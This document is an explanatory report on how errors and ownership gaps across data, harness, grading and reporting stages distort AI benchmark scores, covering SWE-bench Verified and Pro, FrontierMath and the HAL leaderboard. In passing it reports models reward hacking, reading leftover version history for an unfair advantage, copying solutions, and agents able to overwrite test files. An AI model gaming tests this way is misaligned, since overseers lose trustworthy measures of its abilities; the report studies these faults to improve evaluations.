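# Accountability gaps when AI model evaluations are split across teams

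## The stages of a model evaluation and who answers for each

In an evaluation of an AI model, someone gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Developers run evaluations to follow a model's progress during training, to compare it with competing models, and to judge whether it could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many people use to compare models. The scores appear in launch announcements, on public leaderboards and in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards.

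OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how an evaluator used to test a chatbot by asking it a question, reading the answer and judging it. Today's models also work as agents that use tools, keep track of information over many steps, and change files or databases. To test an agent, someone also has to build software around the model, supply machines for it to act on, and find a way to check what state it left them in. Different people often do these jobs. The evaluation pipeline is the full set of stages from test tasks to published result, and a stage's owner is the person, team or organisation answerable for it. The published number can be wrong even when every stage has a capable owner.

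### From task to headline

A score passes through the stages below on its way to a decision. The last column lists the typical owner of each stage, though ownership varies between companies and tests.

| Stage | What comes in | What goes out | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A skill or risk to measure | Tasks with reference answers | Domain experts, product teams, outside specialists |
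| Harness | Tasks and a model | Runs and their transcripts | An evaluation infrastructure team or an outside tester |
| Test environment | The files, machines and network a task needs | A clean copy for each run | The infrastructure team or a contractor |
| Grading | Transcripts, final states, reference answers | A mark for each run | The task's author or the benchmark's maintainers |
| Analysis | Marks | A score | The researchers who ran the test |
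| Reporting | Scores | A system card, leaderboard or announcement | The developer or the leaderboard's operator |
| Release decision | The report and other evidence | A launch, extra safeguards or a delay | The developer's management |

A reference answer is the solution or test that the grader treats as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good task as one where two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. It also advises task writers to produce a working solution for each task and run it through the grader, to show that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. After trying several arrangements, Anthropic gave the core infrastructure to dedicated evaluation teams and had domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the tests. So even within one company, the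 people who write a task usually don't maintain the software that runs it.

The harness is the software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test, and its owner has considerable influence over the score. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a long task with a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions, but never complete it with a simpler one. The score also depends on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and a score from weak elicitation is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

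Harness faults can go unnoticed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a prompt that is too long for the model, so the server drops the end of it without a warning. The model then fails a question it never received, which looks like a lack of ability in the results.

The test environment consists of the machines, files and network in which the model acts. Each run should start from a clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic staff saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. This kind of contamination raises scores, while a memory shortage on the test machines can make many runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the model.

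The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may work from the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did in one run, or from the final state of the environment. The two can conflict, as when an agent reports that it has booked a flight but the database has no reservation. A grader can also give credit for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut the task's author did not intend.

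Analysis turns marks on individual runs into a score, and analysts have some choice in how to do this. If a model succeeds on three runs out of four, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. An analyst can honestly publish either figure from the same transcripts. Deciding which successes to count is harder. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. According to OpenAI, METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

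At the reporting stage, a company combines results from separate pipelines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Its figures for rival models come mostly from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. Anthropic therefore ran only some of the tests, and two numbers side by side in a table may come from tests with different harnesses, budgets and graders.

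The release decision comes last. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house but also engaged third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence. Their input contributes to Anthropic's launch decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level of dangerous capability. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level, with internal and external experts as needed. If the model has reached that level, Google's rule is to release it only after judging that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

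### Handoffs and the gaps between owners

A handoff is the point at which one owner's output becomes another owner's input. Errors can arise there when two pieces that look sound separately don't match. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare the parts of each task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the model being tested had to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, which spell out a molecule's structure, but the grading script searched the list for a drug's ordinary name, so a model that followed the instruction would fail. In another task, the instruction named one data file and the reference solution read a different one. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks over several rounds, but the creators later confirmed twelve defects that Tu and colleagues reported.

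A cross-check is a review of a stage's output by someone other than the stage's owner. It can be shallow, as when a colleague reads a score and finds it plausible, or it can be a re-derivation, in which the colleague recomputes the result from lower-level records such as transcripts or raw marks. Even the sender of a score can benefit from going back to the records. In Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account, an Anthropic employee named Buleandra had what looked like evidence of a large improvement in a newer model, ready for the company's research team, but checked the transcripts first. The model had started adding a clause to its database queries that limited the number of rows returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Without that check, the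 research team would have received a score with no visible sign of the problem. Extra checkers add less protection when they have a shared blind spot, a kind of error they tend to miss for the same reason.

An accountability gap exists when every stage has an owner but nobody is answerable for a particular fault or for checking for it. If one team maintains the instructions, another maintains the grading script, and each reviews its own files, nobody is responsible for comparing the two. Neither team is then answerable for a mismatch like the one over drug names. El Filali and Bedar list missing ownership as a common cause of misleading agent scores because test suites decay when nobody has to maintain them.

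Being answerable for a task is different from doing it. The person answerable for grading has to explain a wrong mark and get it corrected, whoever wrote the faulty line in the grading script. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed asking what each person caused, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely. On this view, ignorance is a weak excuse if mistakes of that kind were probable and the person should have known it. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) also proposes naming particular people to oversee the process itself, with a duty to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. Overseers need both independence and close knowledge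 of the work, and Thompson concedes that these can conflict.

### How 80 becomes 65

Suppose a model would solve 80 of 100 tasks in a fault-free test. Ten of the tasks have wrong reference answers, so the grader fails every attempt at them, correct or not. Of the runs on the other 90 tasks, 10% never reach the grader, perhaps because a machine times out or a file lands in the wrong folder, and the software records each of them as a fail. If both defects fall evenly across the tasks the model can and cannot solve, it keeps 90% of its successes after the first defect and 90% of what is left after the second:

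80 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8

The published score is about 65, but it would have been 80 without defects in the data and the harness. If the data owner audited the tasks, they would find ten bad ones in a hundred. The harness owner would find one run in ten missing. Either owner might decide to accept a 10% defect. The 15-point loss appears only when somebody combines the two defects, and the downstream analyst is badly placed to do so because they receive only a hundred passes and fails, with no way to tell a false fail from a real one. The loss grows with the number of stages, and five stages with a 5% defect each would reduce a score of 80 to about 62.

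The result depends on the assumption that the defects are spread evenly. The score would stay at 80 if both defects hit only tasks the model would have failed anyway, and would drop to 61 if they hit only tasks it would have solved. An analyst who noticed the missing runs and excluded them would publish about 71, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. Errors can also cancel out. If the grader rewarded shortcuts on fifteen of the tasks now marked as failed, the score would return to about 80, and anyone who compared it with expectations would be satisfied.

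Reading transcripts would help more than repeating the whole test, since the same wrong answers and leaky software would produce roughly the same 65, with a narrower margin of error. About 15 of the 35 recorded fails are false, so someone who picked ten fails at random and checked the model's work against the task could expect to find about four that should have been passes. This is a good argument for Anthropic's rule that nobody accepts a score until someone has examined the test in detail and read some transcripts.

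### What depends on the number

Fifteen points matter because, as El Filali and Bedar point out, organisations use scores to approve a deployment, expand what a system may do unsupervised, or roll back a change.

Safety thresholds leave particularly little room for error. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, to test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus from start to finish, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If one run in ten had been wrongly scored as zero without anyone noticing, the scores would have been about 0.73 and 0.78, both below 0.80. The harm here would probably have been small, because Anthropic weighs these scores alongside expert testing and had already chosen to treat earlier models as able to help with known weapons. But with the first model to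 come near a threshold, an error that lowers the score could hide a dangerous capability.

On another of Anthropic's virology tests, two models swapped places when the company updated its implementation to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old implementation, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful for its risk judgement, which seems fair, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores would have no reason to suspect that the order depended on the implementation. Small test sets have a related weakness, because one or two faulty tasks make up a sizeable part of the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists, among its cybersecurity evidence, 11 of 12 hard challenges solved on one set and none of 13 solved end to end on a newer set. The company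 recorded that the model had met the alert threshold but not reached the dangerous level.

An error that raises a score misleads buyers. A company that chose GPT-5.4 for day-long jobs because of METR's uncorrected 13-hour estimate would have got a model with less than half that range.

Outsiders have difficulty tracing any such error to an owner because public records show organisations more clearly than the teams within them. Google states that it has defined and allocated responsibilities for assessing risk across all levels of the organisation, but names no team or role. Its guidance for developers mentions "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team runs for governance and review. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments mentions its Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science and Safeguards teams, and lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart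 and METR as outside evaluators. Such descriptions show that checkers exist and roughly where they sit, but seldom who was responsible for a particular grader or for comparing two teams' work. The EU's AI Act places the duty to evaluate on the provider as a whole. Several of the documented cases therefore concern handoffs between organisations, or between components that different groups maintain, where outsiders can examine both sides.

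## Test sets that passed expert review and were still wrong: SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

Every later stage of an evaluation pipeline treats the reference answers as correct, so errors in them are hard to notice. Benchmark owners usually rely on expert review to prevent these errors. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath both had expert review but later turned out to contain many faulty tasks.

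### How hidden tests grade a coding task

The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, contains tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of something wrong or missing in the software. A developer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change containing both a fix and tests. The tests are short programs that run the software and check what it does.

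The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and must write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass if the fix is correct. A second set passes both before and after a correct fix, and is used to catch fixes that break something else. The model isn't shown either set, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

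OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers wrote these tests to validate one particular change, often after a long exchange with the project's maintainers. The developers had no reason to make their tests accept every other change that would have worked. The benchmark's creators then used the tests for grading but left out the exchange with the maintainers.

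### The 2024 review and the 2026 audit

OpenAI knew about this weakness in 2024. Some of the original tests rejected correct repairs, some issue descriptions left out things the tests required, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. OpenAI had three software developers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs its own evaluations, 93 developers took part. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released the resulting set of 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* called them "verified to be non-problematic by our human annotators". In a later review, Epoch AI also judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low.

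In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that contradicted this. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any task that an engineer flagged. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original repair that wasn't in the description. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable should hold. The developer who made the original repair wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function by that name. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, or without a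 new function, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that finds solutions to equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. It used to miss the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, and the task description covers only that. But the developer's pull request fixed three issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models make the described repair correctly and then fail on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

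The audit puts a floor under the error rate of the whole set:

138 × 0.594 ≈ 82 faulty tasks, and 82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

It would be a mistake to apply the 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks and conclude that almost 300 are faulty. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail, so tasks with such tests will be overrepresented in the sample.

Some of the other 362 tasks may also be faulty. If a test is too lenient, wrong solutions pass and the task looks solved, so an audit of failures misses it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 26 tasks, without a correct repair. If none of these are among OpenAI's 82, the faulty share rises to about 22%.

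At the time of the audit, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would have scored 83.6%, so most of the points the best model missed would have been lost to faults in the test. But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them suggests how. The tests for that task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require, and GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

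This is contamination, meaning the model had seen the material in training. To check how widespread it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, which weakens the evidence a little, although a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. Contamination raises scores, while narrow tests lower them. A model that has memorized the function's name can pass a test that would fail a better programmer who had never seen the project. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

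### Why three reviewers missed the faults

Three developers had reviewed each of those 82 tasks in 2024. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them that each issue came with a pull request that solved it, and that an engineer taking the test would get the issue text without that solution. The reviewers had to judge whether the description was specific enough and whether the tests were fair.

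Reviewers had the repair and its tests in front of them but had to judge the task as if they hadn't seen the repair, which is difficult. After reading a solution that contains `get_annotation`, a reviewer may well find the name obvious. Tu and colleagues attribute many benchmark errors to solution fixation, in which people anchor on a solution they already have, and to the curse of knowledge, in which people struggle to set aside what they know when judging what others could work out. Their explanation concerns benchmark creators, but it fits reviewers who read the same material at least as well. It would also explain why a third reviewer helped so little, since all three had read the same solution and so shared a blind spot.

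Someone could have caught the problem by writing a new fix from the issue text alone and running the hidden tests on it. For the pylint task, that fix would very likely have failed. OpenAI's 2026 account of the earlier review mentions no such step. This check would have taken more work, but not an unreasonable amount. Epoch AI reports that, by the estimates of OpenAI's own reviewers, an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Those estimates assume an engineer who knows the code, but even at double the time, one attempt at each of the 500 tasks would have taken perhaps a thousand hours.

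By 2026, o3's 64 attempts at every task gave OpenAI something close to this check without extra work. When a strong model keeps failing a task that looks easy, an engineer has a reason to inspect the tests. Models in 2024 failed so many tasks that another failure didn't suggest a faulty test.

The open-source developers were responsible for their repairs, SWE-bench's creators for collecting the tasks, and OpenAI for the review. Until OpenAI took it on, nobody had been responsible for making sure the tests graded solutions correctly. Once OpenAI had put "Verified" in the name, the companies reporting scores had little reason to check the tests again. OpenAI found its own error 18 months later and published it.

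### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, saying that it seemed less affected by contamination. OpenAI reported no audit of Pro's tests, although Pro's tasks also came from the history of software projects, which was the source of the narrow and wide tests in Verified.

A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, a correct solution fails because the project's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and written tests to match. They later corrected this, but the benchmark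 contains the early tests.

OpenAI eventually reached a similar view. An automated filter first checked the instructions, model attempts and tests for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents, which could run the tests and inspect the project's files, reviewed the flagged tasks several times before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

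This figure is also likely to be low, since the engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best models must have passed a good number of those to score above 70%. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes. The engineers judged poor test coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Copying would explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

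A commenter under the LessWrong post describes a separate audit of the full set, which put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%. The commenter reports raising the problem in the benchmark's code repository and getting no reply. If this is right, an outsider found the fault and told the people who could fix it, without result.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers

A well-posed math problem has one right answer however it is solved, which should make math test sets less prone to grading errors. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote original problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares that answer with the reference answer. Until June 2026 the set had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems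 in Tier 4.

Other mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (*FrontierMath*, 2024) reported that Epoch also commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and said they would expand the reviews and the rewards for finding errors.

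A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* gave a very different picture. A review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. When version 2 came out on 12 June, the share was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, with another 5 and 7 removed:

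(123 + 12 + 5 + 7) ÷ 350 = 147 ÷ 350 = 42%

That left 338 problems. The faulty share was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%). But Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers, presumably because research-level problems are harder to repair.

Epoch's notices give counts but no explanation for the second review's 5% estimate, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but bad luck in the sampling can be ruled out. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the subsample held only 20, the chance that at most one of those 20 was faulty would be about 3 in 10,000. A larger sample would make a 5% result even less likely. The 2024 estimate describes an early version of the collection, but the later changes could explain the gap only if the later problems were far worse than the early ones, and nothing suggests that they were. If the early problems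 were about as faulty as the rest, the second reviewers caught roughly one error in eight.

Reviewers probably missed many of the errors because the problems were so difficult. A reviewer who has the author's solution, and would need days to produce another, will tend to check that each step seems reasonable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". In a long calculation, a forgotten special case can change the final number while the argument still seems sound.

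At first, the errors didn't show up in model results either. When Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models for FrontierMath's launch in November 2024, none solved more than 2% of the problems, so a problem with a wrong reference answer looked like any other. Once models could solve a large share of the problems, the answers marked wrong became worth checking, because when several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the models may be right.

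The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records signs of this in January 2026, when Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade old answers, and GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 each gained a point. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch had to rerun the stronger models, and two of them solved the corrected problem. A single problem is worth about two percentage points on Tier 4. Epoch also found a wording error in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, which was not the question its author had meant to ask. Because the problem was public, anyone could have spotted the disagreement by comparing the models' answers with the reference answer. The review that found the other errors became public in May.

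According to Epoch AI, scores rose across the board on version 2 of FrontierMath and the ranking of models stayed much the same, as expected if every model fails the faulty problems. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between two models, but they badly misled anyone using FrontierMath to judge how good AI had become at mathematics. If all 147 errors made the reference answer impossible to reach by correct reasoning, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on version 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 of version 2.

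### Who pays for FrontierMath and who can see it

Few people had the access needed to find these errors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problem statements and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch keeps the solutions to those 50 problems, which form the held-out set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI later paid for harder problems too.

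Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the announcement of o3, whose FrontierMath score was later disputed. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch has said it should have been more open, and has promised to tell contributors about funding and access in advance.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected to the held-out set. One Epoch official had implied that it already existed, while another said the team was still working on it. Romer's more lasting objection is that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen, and OpenAI also receives the problem statements in the held-out set. Epoch replies that no developer has the solutions, which allows an independent test. Both points are fair, because withholding the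 solutions stops a company from training on the answer key, but a company with the statements can still have its own mathematicians work on the problems.

Keeping solutions secret doesn't prevent errors in the answer key and makes them harder to find, because only Epoch and its reviewers can check the reference answers to the held-out problems. If a model from a rival developer such as Anthropic or Google fails a faulty problem, the developer can't read the problem and contest the mark. OpenAI could have checked most of the set, but it was a customer and had not taken on any duty to do so.

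Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check them, but it also lets models learn the answers. An outsider could find flaws in SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because its public tasks could be downloaded, and models could learn SWE-bench Verified's answers for the same reason. An owner who keeps a benchmark private therefore has to pay for more internal checking than one who publishes, because outsiders can't do any.

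### What systematic audits find

To find out whether such faults are typical, Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks for agents. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the model has succeeded. Reporting includes whether the creators disclose known weaknesses. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten for their popularity and range, so the proportions may not hold for benchmarks in general, but leading companies used these tests.

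They also ran experiments to see how far some of the flaws moved scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On deliberately impossible requests, an agent that does nothing passes | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100%, with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
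| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), browser tasks | Real websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. SWE-Lancer stored its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and replace the contents without the password.

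Most of these errors inflate the model's score, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that were too hard to pass. Much of the difference comes from where each group looked. OpenAI started from tasks a model had failed, while Zhu and colleagues ran agents that should have failed and found that they passed. An owner who uses only one of these methods will miss most of the errors the other would catch.

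A person still has to work through the checklist. Tu and colleagues, who found the drug-name mismatch in ScienceAgentBench, automated part of the job with a tool called BenchGuard. It gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, grading script and test environment settings in one prompt and asks it to find contradictions among them. The researchers sort the faults into 14 types. Three concern the reference solution, which can have the wrong method, data or output format. Five concern grading: a grader tied to one approach, a check on something the task didn't ask for, a script that can't handle valid formats, bad numerical tolerances, and a failure to allow for random variation. An instruction can be incomplete, contradictory or impossible to follow, and an environment can lack software, point to the wrong file path or run short of resources.

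The best measure of BenchGuard comes from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues broke the revisions down into 24 faults. They then had five models look for faults without seeing the revisions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, pinpointed 13 of the 24, and the weakest found 8. Together the five found 20, or 23 counting findings that identified the right area but not the exact fault. Requiring at least three models to agree reduced the total to 11, so the benefit came from combining the models' separate findings. Detection rates on ScienceAgentBench are higher but less informative, because BenchGuard was used to find the 12 confirmed defects there in the first place.

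Pooling also adds a lot of noise. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of them matched nothing in the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real contradiction. Merging duplicates left five faults that the experts had apparently missed, including a grading script that removes the minus sign from an answer. In another, which all five models flagged, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. The experts may have let this pass because they could see a scientific reason for dropping the samples.

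The remaining 248 findings, about two-thirds of everything the models reported, were general complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, requests for information that the harness already supplies, or small points of clarification. Sorting them took less than an hour in a single pass, and running the models cost under $15. At that price, a benchmark owner has little excuse for not running such an audit before release, though Tu and colleagues have not yet extended BenchGuard to repository-level coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

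Someone still has to decide which findings are right and change the benchmark. Tu and colleagues advise against applying repairs automatically because a repair can alter what a task measures. For ScienceAgentBench, the original team did this and released a corrected version, which moved published scores up or down by two points or less. On ProgramBench, where models have to rebuild existing programs, an audit of 200 tasks produced 114 likely findings. The maintainers confirmed some of them but had not released a corrected version when Tu and colleagues published.

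## Scoring bugs that produced plausible numbers: HAL, τ²-bench and METR

A benchmark with sound tasks and a fair grading rule can still produce wrong scores, because the software that runs the agent, applies the rule, adds up the cost and stores the result can have bugs. Audits such as the one by Zhu and colleagues mostly examine the tasks and the rule. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the software behind two public leaderboards and found four errors. None caused a crash or an impossible value, and Liu found each one only by recomputing published figures from lower-level records.

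One of the two was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, whose creators wanted to prevent such errors. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, all on shared software meant to remove common implementation bugs. Many of HAL's components came from other groups, including the benchmarks, Weave, which logs each call to a model, and LiteLLM, which lets one program use models from different companies. The team found bugs in both Weave and LiteLLM and helped to fix them.

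Three of Liu's four errors were in HAL, although HAL also had checks on its results. The team used language models to read the logs from four benchmarks and found that the worked examples in a harness called Few-Shot contained tasks from the test. The team removed Few-Shot's results in December 2025, according to HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) was then published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after peer review.

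### A harness that left before the grader ran

TAU-bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader mainly checks whether the airline's database ends up in the correct state. HAL ran nine models on these tasks under two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. Anyone choosing between the two harnesses would have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much worse at this job.

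The benchmark grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or because the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. This is a natural rule, since the agent may still change a booking during the conversation. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits, which is also a natural way to finish. But the simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal. When it doesn't, the conversation never formally ends, the grader never runs, and the software stores a zero.

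The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy across all its runs of the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's barely moved. For the nine models that ran under both harnesses, the 13-point gap closed to a tie. Six of them show how unevenly the error fell:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every run graded |
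|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but its leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset those deficits overall. Each of its scores comes from 40 to 82 runs. With 41 runs, chance will often move a score near 0.4 by seven or eight points, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

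The 0.43 also needs careful interpretation, because most of the gain comes from lookup tasks, where the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, including one that does nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. But that rise includes 23 runs that HAL had recorded as failures without grading them. They pass when graded, and in every one the agent had made the required change.

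The harness determines how the Generalist ends a conversation, whichever model is inside it, so a failure to end one properly reflects the harness rather than the model, even if it deserves to count as a failure. Nothing on the leaderboard told readers that "accuracy" included a test of this. Another HAL page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, also warns of known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks. Neither 0.30 nor 0.43 is therefore a good measure of skill at customer service. The comparison between the two harnesses is more reliable because both were tested on the same tasks and, after Liu's correction, graded in the same way.

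### Costs counted twice

HAL lists each run's cost alongside its accuracy so that readers can find agents that are both accurate and cheap. When a harness calls a model through a wrapper library, the logging tool records the wrapper's call and, nested inside it, the call from the model provider's own client, which helps with tracing faults. HAL's cost code added up the tokens in every entry so that no call would be missed, but it charged twice for the same response because both entries described it.

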